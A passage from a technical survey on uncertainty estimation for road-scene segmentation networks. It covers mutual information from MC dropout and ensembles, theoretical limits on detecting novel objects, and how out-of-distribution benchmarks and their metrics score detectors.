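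The crate is a novel object, but its mutual information is zero because every sample gives the same wrong prediction with the same confidence. Four samples therefore provide no more information than one, and predictive entropy is as low as it was for a single prediction. Experiments are needed to measure how often novel objects in real images behave like this crate.

Real samples are rarely so extreme. If two samples give road 90% and car 10%, and the other two give the reverse, predictive entropy stays at 0.693 but MI drops to 0.368. The remaining 0.325 is expected entropy, the average entropy of the individual samples.

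### What a small number of samples misses

With *T* samples, MI cannot exceed log *T*, so two samples can produce at most 0.693 nats. The estimate is also too low on average when *T* is small. This bias comes from predictive entropy, which is underestimated because the average of a few samples tends to lie closer to those samples than the average of infinitely many would. Expected entropy is unbiased because it is a plain average of the samples' entropies.

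If exactly half of endless runs on the novel object gave 100% road and half gave 100% car, the true MI would be 0.693. Four independent runs all agree one time in eight, which gives an estimated MI of zero. Half the time they split three to one, for an MI of 0.562, and three-eighths of the time they split evenly, for an MI of 0.693. The average estimate is 0.541, or 22% too low. With ten runs, the average rises to 0.640, and the chance that all ten agree is 0.2%. When the disagreement is mild, the average estimate from *T* samples is about (1 − 1/*T*) times the true value.

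A detector can still work when MI is uniformly too low, as long as engineers choose its threshold using the same number of samples. Rare disagreement is harder to catch. If one run in twenty labels a crate as something other than road, four runs will all miss this 81% of the time, and fifty runs will all miss it 8% of the time. In an ensemble, the same few networks label every pixel of the crate, so if they happen to agree, the detector can miss the whole object.

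Kendall and Gal used 50 samples. Müller and colleagues tried between 5 and 20 and found that the number had only a minor effect. But their uncertainty score was the entropy of averaged probabilities, so the result does not show that five samples are enough to estimate MI.

### Where to place the dropout

Samples can differ only from the first random layer onwards. If the earlier layers give a crate the same features as asphalt, every sample starts from those features, and dropout in the later layers can only vary how the network classifies asphalt.

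Mukhoti and Gal kept dropout out of the shallow layers, following a hypothesis from earlier research that the low-level features in these layers would be much the same in any plausible network, so fixed weights would be adequate. Kendall and Gal used a DenseNet with dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer. *U-SEG*, a 2026 comparison of uncertainty methods for segmentation, confines dropout to part of the decoder at a rate of 0.1.

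The best placement for MC dropout depends on the detector. According to the supplement to *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, moving it from the first candidate layer to the last cut the average calibration error of RT-DETRx from 0.073 to 0.042 but raised that of Faster R-CNN from 0.236 to 0.254.

The size of MI also depends partly on the drop rate, which the engineer chooses. At a rate of zero the samples are identical, and higher rates generally make them differ more. MI values from two differently built networks are therefore not directly comparable. Concrete dropout, a variant that Mukhoti and Gal also tested, adjusts the rates during training.

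### The effect on accuracy

Bayesian DeepLab reached 78.05% mean intersection over union (mIoU), the standard measure of segmentation accuracy, on the Cityscapes validation images. The published figure for DeepLab-v3+ without the added dropout layers was 79.14%. Concrete dropout reached 79.12%.

Kendall and Gal saw no loss on CamVid, a small set of road scenes, where the score was 67.1% without sampling and 67.2% with it. TorchUncertainty's *Monte Carlo Dropout for Semantic Segmentation on MUAD*, a software tutorial on synthetic road scenes, compares one trained network with and without sampling. Ten samples raised its mIoU from 50.74% to 50.87%, but the calibration error also rose, from 1.7% to 2.8%. Both networks already had dropout in their design, so the loss in Bayesian DeepLab may come from adding strong dropout to a network designed without it, not from sampling.

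*U-SEG* reports that changes in segmentation accuracy can also contribute significantly to how well a system detects its own failures. A better uncertainty estimate may not make up for a network that makes more mistakes.

### Running time

Gal and Ghahramani write that the runs can be done concurrently, so sampling takes no longer than a single prediction. This requires enough memory for all the runs at once. A year later, Kendall and Gal found that running them concurrently was often unrealistic for large images. Their network took 150 milliseconds to process one 640 by 480 pixel image, and taking 50 samples often made it 50 times slower. At that rate, each image takes 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 100 metres.

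If only the last few layers contain dropout, the system can compute everything before them once and repeat only those layers for each sample, which Kendall and Gal describe as economical for networks such as ResNet. The members of an ensemble can run in parallel on separate processors. Memory is easier to save, because MI requires only running totals of the probabilities and the entropies, so the system can discard each sample after adding it to both.

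*U-SEG* measured the time per image on a recent graphics card and found it roughly proportional to the number of samples. It also tried a shortcut that averages the samples inside the network and runs the remaining layers only once. This was the fastest option, but segmentation and uncertainty estimates were both poor. MI cannot be computed with this shortcut, because the network outputs only one set of probabilities.

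### Samples of label maps

Some networks can produce several samples with fixed weights. Kendall and Gal built one to model noise in the data. For each pixel, the network predicts a mean and a variance for every raw score. Each sample is then drawn by adding random noise with that variance to the means and applying the softmax. The network runs only once, so extra samples require negligible computation.

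The noise in this design is independent across pixels, so a single sample looks speckled, unlike an outline a person might draw. Two later designs produce coherent label maps. The probabilistic U-Net feeds a short random vector into the final layers of a U-Net, a network common in medical imaging, and each new vector yields a complete, plausible segmentation. Stochastic segmentation networks draw the raw scores of all pixels from one joint distribution that includes correlations between pixels, so a whole edge can shift together.

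These methods suit images on which experts disagree. Suppose four radiologists outline the same lesion in each of many scans, and a network learns to produce outlines that vary as theirs do. If two of the four would include a particular pixel, about half of the sampled maps will include it. Each map gives the pixel a probability near 0 or 1, so MI is about 0.693 nats, the same as for the novel object in the table.

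Here, however, the value reflects ambiguity in the data. More scans of the same kind would not reduce it, because the radiologists would still disagree. MI measures how much the label depends on whatever varies between samples, which in this case is the random vector, not the weights. It is evidence of epistemic uncertainty only if the samples come from different weights.

A system can use both kinds of sample. To isolate the disagreement among weights, it should average several noisy predictions within each dropout run, then compute MI across the runs. With Kendall and Gal's noise model, drawing the noisy predictions repeats only the softmax, so the dropout runs still take nearly all the computing time.

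## Whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs

Samples from different weights can reveal novel objects only if they disagree more about those objects than about familiar ones. The usual argument that they will has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training data pin the model down where data exist, so plausible models agree on familiar inputs.
2. Plausible models diverge on inputs unlike the training data.
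3. The samples represent the plausible models.
4. Disagreement among the samples therefore marks unfamiliar inputs.

A plausible model here is a setting of the weights with reasonable probability under the Bayesian posterior. The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but each has exceptions.

### Agreement on familiar inputs

More data should bring the plausible models closer together. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They took ten samples per image, either from a deep ensemble or from a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of one trained network. Mutual information (MI) generally fell as the training set grew. But it was also rather low for most classifiers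 trained on very little data, even though these made many mistakes, so agreement between samples is weak evidence that the training data were enough to determine the answer.

Training data also cover the known classes unevenly. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) point out that ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, contains relatively few ambiguous images, so models learn less about them. The samples can therefore disagree about a known object that is rare or hard to make out, such as a person in a rare pose. This disagreement is a false alarm for a novelty detector, but it may still be a useful warning.

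### How the prior shapes disagreement elsewhere

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, use a thought experiment to dispute the claim that plausible models disagree more on inputs far from the training data. Suppose only two functions are possible, *g* and *h*, and they differ at every input. Observations generated by *g* soon rule out *h*. Only *g* is then left, so there is no disagreement on any input, however unfamiliar.

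Real networks can represent a vast number of functions, and Bayesian inference starts from a prior that makes some of them more likely than others before any data arrive. The network's architecture and the prior on its weights together determine this prior over functions. Functions that match on every training input fit the data equally well, so how much they differ on other inputs depends on the prior.

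D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, develop the argument using Gaussian processes, models that put a prior directly on functions. With a suitable prior on its weights, an infinitely wide neural network becomes a Gaussian process, and for regression, the prediction of a number, the posterior can be exact. Any failure is then a failure of Bayesian inference with that prior, and a poor approximation cannot be the cause. The prior is given by a kernel $k(x, x')$, which measures how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the variance of the plausible functions at a new input $x_*$ is

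$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i),$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the training data and the new input. The first term is the variance before training, and the sum is the part that the data remove.

With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the remaining variance rises away from the training inputs, as it must for the argument for sampling to hold. The first term of the variance is the same everywhere, and the sum subtracted from it shrinks as the new input moves away from the training inputs. With a prior variance of 1 and one training point with a noise variance of 0.01, for example, the remaining variance is 0.01 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of one length scale (the kernel's unit of distance) and almost 1 at three.

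If we replace this prior with a straight line through the origin whose unknown slope also has variance 1, and put the training point at *x* = 1, the variance at that point is still 0.01. But the variance is zero at *x* = 0, where there is no training data, because every line in the prior passes through the origin. At *x* = 4, three units from the training point, it is only 0.16. This model also uses exact Bayesian inference, but its uncertainty is a poor guide to where the data were.

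D'Angelo and Henning found that ReLU networks lack the useful properties of the RBF kernel. The networks' prior variance changes with the input, and their kernel does not track the distance between inputs. On a two-dimensional dataset, exact inference for an infinitely wide ReLU network gave uncertainty that followed the data less closely than the RBF kernel's did. Finite networks behaved similarly when D'Angelo and Henning sampled the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but closely approximates the true posterior.

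In an image experiment, an infinitely wide ReLU network learned to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. Its uncertainty was much higher for the most uncertain test digit than for the least uncertain picture of clothing. This compares two extreme cases, so it shows that the scores for digits and clothing overlap, but not how often.

D'Angelo and Henning suspect that good generalisation and high uncertainty on novel inputs may conflict. They fitted data with a known periodic pattern using two kernels, an RBF kernel and a periodic one. The periodic kernel had a lower average test error (0.014 against 0.029, with a wide spread around both figures). But its uncertainty did not show where the data ended, because its plausible functions all continued the pattern in much the same way. If the design of a road-scene network similarly favours one way of extending "road" to new surfaces, every plausible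 network may label the crate as road.

These results come mostly from low-dimensional regression problems, as Henning and colleagues acknowledge, so they do not prove that sampling fails on street scenes. But they do show that Bayesian inference does not guarantee more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, as it had seemed to. Some architectures avoid the problem, at least in low dimensions. For example, D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine activations have a kernel much like the RBF kernel.

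*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares five Bayesian scores with four deterministic ones on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The Bayesian scores outperformed their deterministic counterparts when there were 5,000 training images or fewer. In theory, sampling should help most with small datasets, because they leave many models plausible. However, the new scores use expected logits, which are the network's raw outputs averaged over the plausible weights, so their success may come from better averages rather than from disagreement between models.

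### Disagreement very far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input can make a single ReLU network almost certain of one class. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends this analysis to sets of networks, such as ensembles or dropout samples, and lets one feature of the input grow without limit. The input eventually enters a region where each network's raw scores are linear. If every raw score there depends on the growing feature, the softmax probabilities approach fixed values. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the maximum softmax probability, the variance across samples, predictive entropy and mutual information then approach fixed values too.

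They conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, but their theorem does not determine whether MI settles at a high or a low value. MI goes to zero if all the networks become certain of the same class. If they split evenly between two classes, it settles at a high value, and a detector would flag the input. The theorem does show that MI cannot keep rising as an input becomes stranger.

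The result also has exceptions, mainly along class boundaries that run parallel to the growing feature. Like the theorem of Hein and colleagues, it describes a limit outside the valid range of pixel values.

### What dropout samples cannot represent

Even if models sampled from the true posterior disagreed on unfamiliar inputs, models sampled from a simpler approximation to it might not. MC dropout samples from one such approximation, according to the theory of Gal and Ghahramani. Another common choice is a mean-field approximation, in which each weight varies independently with its own mean and variance.

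Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that both substitutes can miss uncertainty between two groups of training data. The proof for dropout applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose inputs are not themselves subject to dropout. The variance of such a network's output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

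where $a_i(x)$ is the value that enters hidden unit *i*, $w_i$ is the weight on that unit's output and *b* is a constant added at the end. Each $a_i$ changes linearly with the input. Its squared ReLU is therefore zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions is also convex, and a convex function on a line segment never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the network is confident at two clusters of data, it must be confident everywhere on the line between them. For mean-field networks the bound is looser and covers only certain lines. On those, the variance in between cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the ends.

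Unlike some of its approximations, the true posterior can be more uncertain between clusters of training data than at them. Foong and colleagues fitted networks to two separate clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, used to approximate the true posterior closely, gave much higher uncertainty in the gap, while dropout and mean-field networks were as confident there as at the data.

Segmentation networks have many layers, and depth removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both approximations can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. But training did not reach these solutions. In networks of various depths, the uncertainty in the gap was often about ten times too small. In one test, they started from weights that already gave the right uncertainty there, and further training removed it.

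They also measured the practical effect on a dataset with 14 input features, where a model chose which points to have labelled next by picking those with the highest variance. For a dropout network with one hidden layer, this gave a test error of 0.69, against 0.22 for picking at random. With three hidden layers it was slightly better than random, at 0.38 against 0.43. With exact inference in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, picking by variance reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.04.

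*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more hopeful reading of the result for deep networks. In its experiments on synthetic data, a mean-field network with one hidden layer showed little uncertainty between clusters, while one with three layers showed a significant amount, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These experiments varied the "temperature", which changes the balance between the prior and the data. Foong and colleagues did not consider this adjustment. Depth therefore seems to help under some training procedures. Neither set of experiments involved a segmentation network with dropout in only a few layers.

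The argument for deep ensembles is that their members are more diverse than the samples produced by methods such as dropout. Ulmer and Cinà cite work by Wilson and Izmailov suggesting that these methods tend to explore a single mode of the posterior (one cluster of good weight settings), whereas ensemble members often land in several. In Ulmer and Cinà's own plots of a two-dimensional dataset, dropout and an ordinary ensemble both had large areas of constant uncertainty, while an ensemble trained to make its members differ had fewer. The plots do not all use the same uncertainty score, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it.

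Ensemble members can be diverse and still agree about novel objects. Ordinary ensemble training does not reward members for disagreeing on an object absent from the training data, such as a tiger. Members with the same architecture and training images may also generalize in the same way, labeling the same non-human objects as "person".

### Conflict and ignorance

Suppose the samples do represent the plausible models. Reading their MI as epistemic uncertainty still assumes that MI measures a lack of knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues argue that it measures conflict. They compare two states of belief about an input that belongs to one of two classes, say car and road:

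- Every probability of "car" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. MI is 0.28 bits (0.19 nats), and expected entropy is 0.72 bits.
- The probability of "car" is either 0 or 1, and both are equally plausible. MI is 1 bit (0.69 nats), and expected entropy is zero.

The first state is a common way to represent complete ignorance. The second treats the input as a clear case and leaves only its class uncertain. A measure of ignorance should be higher for the first, but MI is more than three times as high for the second. Predictive entropy is 1 bit in both.

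The problem also affects how MI ranks inputs, and a detector depends on that ranking. The known person in a rare pose, for whom the samples are confident but evenly split, would get a higher MI than a novel object that the network cannot classify at all. Most of the uncertainty about the novel object would appear in expected entropy, which is supposed to measure ambiguity in the data. MI is used on borders because it leaves out expected entropy, but leaving it out could also discard much of the evidence of novelty.

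Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both the Laplace approximation and the deep ensemble. Almost all of the increase was in MI with the Laplace approximation, as expected in theory, but it was split between MI and expected entropy with the ensemble. Uncertainty about the same new shapes was therefore measured as mostly epistemic with the Laplace approximation and partly aleatoric with the ensemble. Total uncertainty was also about five times as high with the Laplace approximation.

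The separation between the two kinds of uncertainty also fails on familiar data. More training data does not change the true ambiguity of the images, but in three of four experiments, expected entropy fell as the training set grew. Wimmer and colleagues explain that expected entropy is only the model's current estimate of that ambiguity. When the model has learned little, the estimate is unreliable, and so is the separation.

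### How closely the two parts move together

Mucsányi and colleagues tested the split on a larger scale, computing MI and expected entropy for twelve methods that provide a distribution over predictions, including MC dropout and deep ensembles. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the methods. If the correlation were 1, both scores would put the images in the same order, and MI would add nothing to a ranking by expected entropy.

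Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also scarce in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, using a different formula for splitting the uncertainty. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and a score based on how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The high correlations are therefore not simply a property of ImageNet.

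In tests of detecting unfamiliar images, the best score computed from the samples often did not measure disagreement. The shallow ensemble, a network with one shared body and several output layers, did only about as well as a single ordinary network when the components of the standard split were used instead of the best score.

The unfamiliar images in this test were corrupted ImageNet photographs, which represent covariate shift rather than new classes, so the ranking of scores might differ for novel objects. The correlations also describe whole images, while within a street scene MI and expected entropy can diverge along object borders, as the maps by Mukhoti and Gal suggest. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence against reading MI as a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty than against using it on road scenes.

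### Distributional uncertainty

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, argue for distributional uncertainty as a third kind, which arises from a mismatch between the test data and the training data. In the usual Bayesian account it is part of the uncertainty about the weights. Malinin and Gales consider this impractical, because it is hard to choose a prior and an approximation that make samples agree near the data and diverge far from it. They give the third kind its own term:

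$$P(c \mid x, D) = \iint \underbrace{p(c \mid \mu)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\mu \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{model}}\; d\mu\, d\theta .$$

Here *D* is the training data, θ the network's weights and μ a possible row of class probabilities for input *x*. An ordinary network outputs one such row. The prior network that Malinin and Gales propose outputs a distribution over rows. For a clear picture of a car, this distribution should be concentrated on rows that give "car" nearly all the probability. For a pixel on the border between a car and the road, it should be concentrated on an even split between the two classes, because the pixel is ambiguous. For an unfamiliar object, such as a tiger, it should be spread over all possible rows.

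A prior network can therefore distinguish the border from the tiger even when their average rows are the same, without drawing several samples of the weights. The extra term matters most when there is plenty of data. With enough street images, the posterior might narrow until its samples agree on every input, including the tiger, as in the example with *g* and *h*. A single prior network could still output a widely spread distribution for the tiger.

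It has to learn that response, however. Standard training fixes the average row but not the spread, so Malinin and Gales add training examples from outside the known classes and train the network to spread its distribution evenly on them. Their networks outperformed earlier methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Whether such a network would respond correctly to a tiger depends on how well it generalises from the added examples. D'Angelo and Henning describe a similar difficulty with priors over functions, because the available methods for setting one require someone to specify in advance the inputs on which it should hold.

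It is debatable whether distributional uncertainty is a separate kind of uncertainty. Malinin and Gales suggest responding to it by collecting training data from the unfamiliar source, which is also the usual remedy for epistemic uncertainty. Their case for a separate term is mainly practical, and they describe prior networks as an extra tool consistent with the Bayesian approach.

### Uncertain about the label, or about the input

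Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject detecting novelty with a classifier trained only on known classes. A score based on uncertainty measures doubt about which known label is correct, whereas novelty detection requires determining whether the input comes from the training distribution at all. The two can differ because a known image may be ambiguous and a novel one may resemble a single known class. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane that happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs.

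A network's features may not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance between features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Entropy, energy and the other scores computed from the same network's logits have the same problem.

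To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and novel images to separate the two. Even with the unfair advantage of training on novel images, it could not fully separate the harder ones from the ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find a separation that a linear one misses.

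Li and colleagues also argue that Bayesian methods and ensembles do not remove the mismatch between the two questions. One advantage of an ensemble over a single network is that its members may learn different features. If one member learns a texture that sets crates apart from asphalt, its prediction may differ from the rest. But training encourages a member to learn that texture only if it also helps separate the known classes.

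The argument shows that no score of this kind can come with a guarantee, but it does not establish how often such scores fail. Li and colleagues note that the maximum softmax probability, one of the simplest scores they criticise, remains highly competitive on image benchmarks.

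## How detectors are scored

How competitive a score looks depends on the measure and on the test images. Blum and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for uncertainty, since no annotator can say how unsure a network ought to be about a pixel. Benchmarks therefore test something annotators can label, namely whether novel pixels get higher scores than known ones. A threshold turns the score into an alarm, and three rates describe the result:

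- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of OOD pixels that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of known pixels that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are OOD.

Lowering the threshold catches more OOD pixels but also flags more known ones.

### Three measures of ranking

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the chance that a random OOD pixel has a higher score than a random known pixel.

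Average precision (AP), which some papers write as AuPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With $P_n$ and $R_n$ as the precision and recall at the *n*-th threshold,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\, P_n .$$

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD pixels. Lower is better.

Suppose a detector ranks ten pixels from most to least suspicious, and the two OOD pixels rank first and fourth. The first outranks all eight known pixels and the fourth outranks six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Precision is 1 at rank one and 0.5 at rank four, so AP is 0.75. Catching both OOD pixels also flags two of the eight known ones, so FPR95 is 25%.

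Replacing every known pixel with ten copies of itself leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged but lowers AP to 0.55, because 20 known pixels now rank above the second OOD pixel instead of two. Of the three metrics, only AP depends on how rare OOD pixels are. A detector that guesses at random has an AP roughly equal to the share of pixels that are OOD.

Blum and colleagues consider ROC-based measures unsuitable for such unbalanced data and rank methods by AP. They also report FPR95 because false alarms at high recall matter for safety, although FPR95 is a point on the ROC curve and does not depend on how rare anomalies are. They include mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images because improving detection should not make segmentation much worse.

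### A rare object in a large image

According to Chan and colleagues, obstacles make up 0.12% of the pixels in RoadObstacle21, one of the two datasets in SegmentMeIfYouCan. At that rate, an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, the size of a Cityscapes photograph, has about 2,517 obstacle pixels. If all the other pixels are known, a detector with an FPR95 of 5% catches about 2,391 of them but also flags about 104,700 known pixels, so its precision is 2.2%.

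The same detector has an AUROC of at least 0.95 if its ROC curve is concave. The curve passes through the point with a false positive rate of 0.05 and a true positive rate of 0.95. A concave curve cannot dip below the straight lines that join this point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the area under those lines is exactly 0.95. Without concavity, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 0.90. For half of the flagged pixels to be OOD at 95% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.11%.

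AP and FPR95 can also rank detectors differently. On the LiDAR scans of DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues obtained their highest AP, 12.6%, from a method whose FPR95 was 100%. LIDO had the lowest FPR95, 33%, but an AP of only 4.4%. A detector can have a relatively good AP if it ranks some novel points near the top. FPR95 depends on the novel points that are hardest to detect, and it reaches 100% if more than 5% of all novel points score below every known point.

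### Counting objects instead of pixels

An engineer cannot work out from a precision of 2.2% how often a car would brake unnecessarily, because the 104,700 false-positive pixels could form one large patch on a building or thousands of specks on the road.

Measures that count pixels give large objects more weight. Suppose a test set contains two out-of-distribution (OOD) objects, a cow that covers 80,000 pixels and a crate that covers 800. A detector that flags the whole cow and none of the crate catches 99% of the OOD pixels, more than the 95% that FPR95 requires, but misses one of the two objects. In RoadAnomaly21, a SegmentMeIfYouCan dataset, anomalies take up between 0.5% and 40% of an image, so the largest takes up 80 times as much of its image as the smallest.

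Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected patches of pixels, which they call components. Let *A* be the pixels of one true anomaly, *B* the pixels of all the predicted patches that overlap it, and *C* the pixels of all the other true anomalies. The adjusted intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{sIoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|(A \cup B) \setminus C|} .$$

The ordinary version leaves out *C*, so it penalises a detector for merging neighbouring objects. If a detector flags two adjacent 100-pixel crates as one 220-pixel patch, each crate's ordinary value is 100/220, or 0.45, and its adjusted value is 100/120, or 0.83. Chan and colleagues argue that a car must locate all the anomalous regions but does not need to count the objects in them.

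For false alarms they use component precision, the share of a predicted patch that lies on true anomalies. Here it is 200/220, or 0.91. An anomaly counts as found if its sIoU is above a limit τ, and a predicted patch counts as a false alarm if its precision is τ or lower. These counts of true positives (TP), false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP) give

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FN} + \mathrm{FP}},$$

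which Chan and colleagues average over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75. With τ at 0.5, the detector finds both crates without a false alarm and scores 1. If it also flags three specks of asphalt, the score drops to 0.57, however small the specks are. To limit this effect, the benchmark's standard procedure discards predicted patches of fewer than 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels in RoadObstacle21, based on the smallest true anomalies.

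Patches are formed by applying a threshold to the pixel scores. By default, the benchmark uses the threshold with the best pixel-level $F_1$ on the test images, which requires their labels. A car on the road has no such labels and cannot choose its threshold this way, so the default component scores favour the detector. Teams may submit their own patches instead.

### Which pixels count

Annotators mark some pixels as void, and benchmarks ignore any alarm there. The road datasets use this label very differently.

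The original Lost and Found labels cover only the hazards and a coarse outline of the road. Blum and colleagues found these labels insufficient because the hazards differ clearly in texture from the road but are harder to distinguish from buildings. For their Fishyscapes version, they labelled the rest of the image too, and marked as void anything that was neither a hazard nor in a Cityscapes class.

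In RoadAnomaly21, anomalies are objects that fit no Cityscapes class, and they can appear anywhere in the picture. Chan and colleagues instead label as void things of little interest in a street scene, such as street lights, along with mountains or water in the background and ambiguous cases. In RoadObstacle21, everything outside the road is void. A patch of road that looks different from the rest counts as road, so a detector that flags it raises a false alarm.

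The table compares the datasets. The last column is calculated from published pixel shares or counts. For Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the two pixel columns describe its public validation images.

| Dataset | Test images | Novel objects | Pixels that count | OOD share of those pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 | Real, 9 types, on the road | Road and hazards, 15% of the image | 0.8% |
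| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Pasted, 12 classes | All except void | 2.4% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | Real, from Lost and Found | All except void, 81% of the image | 0.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | Real, 26 types, anywhere | All except void, 96% of the image | 14% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | Real, 31 types, on the road | Road and obstacles, 39% of the image | 0.3% |

An AP of 20% is only slightly better than guessing on RoadAnomaly21 but about 65 times better than guessing on RoadObstacle21. The detector from the earlier example, which catches 95% of the OOD pixels and flags 5% of the known ones, would have a precision of 76% on RoadAnomaly21 and 5.5% on RoadObstacle21. The RoadObstacle21 figure is higher than the 2.2% above because only road pixels can be false alarms there.

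The choice of evaluation region also affects FPR95. Suppose road and other known classes each fill 40% of an image, and a detector flags 1% of the road and 10% of the other known classes. Its false positive rate is 1% if only the road is evaluated and 5.5% if the whole image is. Entropy is often high along the borders between classes, and a road-only test leaves out many of those borders.

### Hidden, pasted and real objects

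When a test's objects are published, its results cannot distinguish a general novelty detector from a classifier that has learned to recognise those objects. Blum and colleagues therefore keep most of their test images hidden and run the programs that teams submit. Chan and colleagues publish their images but keep the labels private, so teams can see what the anomalies look like. The Lost and Found labels are public.

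Pasting objects into existing images is an easy way to create new tests. For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues cut out objects such as sheep, sofas and aeroplanes from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, and pasted them onto Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions, though mammals appear more often in the lower half and birds in the upper half. A companion dataset, Fishyscapes Web, uses objects from recently uploaded web images and changes every three months, so it can test a method on objects that were not online when the method was submitted.

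A detector may respond to traces of image editing, such as a hard edge or mismatched lighting, and be scored as if it had detected novelty. Blum and colleagues adjust brightness, colour and blur to hide them, and they include the real objects of Lost & Found partly to expose detectors that rely on such traces. Chan and colleagues consider synthetic images unrealistic and use only real ones.

Real images have their own limitations. The Lost and Found images show 13 scenes in total, and many are frames from the same few recordings, while each of the 100 RoadAnomaly21 images shows a different scene. But the RoadAnomaly21 images come from the web and vary in location and camera, so a detector faces covariate shift as well as novelty. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot be used to certify a system for the road, because its anomalies do not come close to covering everything a car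 might meet.

### Measures for finding errors

Failure detection asks whether the score is high where the prediction is wrong, so it needs different measures. Mukhoti and Gal divide Cityscapes images into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A patch is accurate if more than half of its pixels have the correct label, and uncertain if its average uncertainty is above the mean for the validation images. From the four possible combinations they compute three numbers:

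- The probability that a patch is accurate, given that the network is certain about it.
- The probability that the network is uncertain about a patch, given that the patch is inaccurate.
- The share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, called PAvPU (patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty).

MC dropout scored 0.987, 0.896 and 0.786 with predictive entropy, and 0.963, 0.672 and 0.827 with mutual information. Entropy therefore caught more of the errors but had a lower PAvPU, because it also flagged more accurate patches.

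PAvPU is a poor measure when errors are rare. Mukhoti and Gal note that if the threshold is so high that every patch counts as certain, PAvPU equals the share of accurate patches. Their three values for MC dropout imply that about 91% of patches were accurate, so a detector that never flagged a patch would have scored about 0.91 and beaten both entropy and mutual information. A detector that flags every patch gets a perfect score on the second measure, the share of inaccurate patches marked uncertain. The three measures are therefore informative only when read together, preferably at several thresholds.

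Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, a framework for testing uncertainty methods in segmentation, question whether flagging individual pixels is useful for this task, because people review whole images. They use a risk-coverage curve instead. The risk of an image is one minus its Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and the true outline:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}} .$$

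Coverage is the share of images that the system accepts without review. Suppose four scans have risks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50. If the system accepts them all, the average risk is 0.20. If it refers the riskiest scan to a doctor, coverage falls to 75% and the average risk of the rest falls to 0.10. If it refers the least risky scan instead, the average risk rises to 0.25.

The area under this curve (AURC) summarises the results at all thresholds in one number, and lower is better. It falls when the score ranks the images better or when the network makes fewer mistakes. To measure the ranking alone, Kahl and colleagues also report the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest value that any ranking of the same predictions could reach. They treat it as a secondary check because ranking bad segmentations well is of little use.

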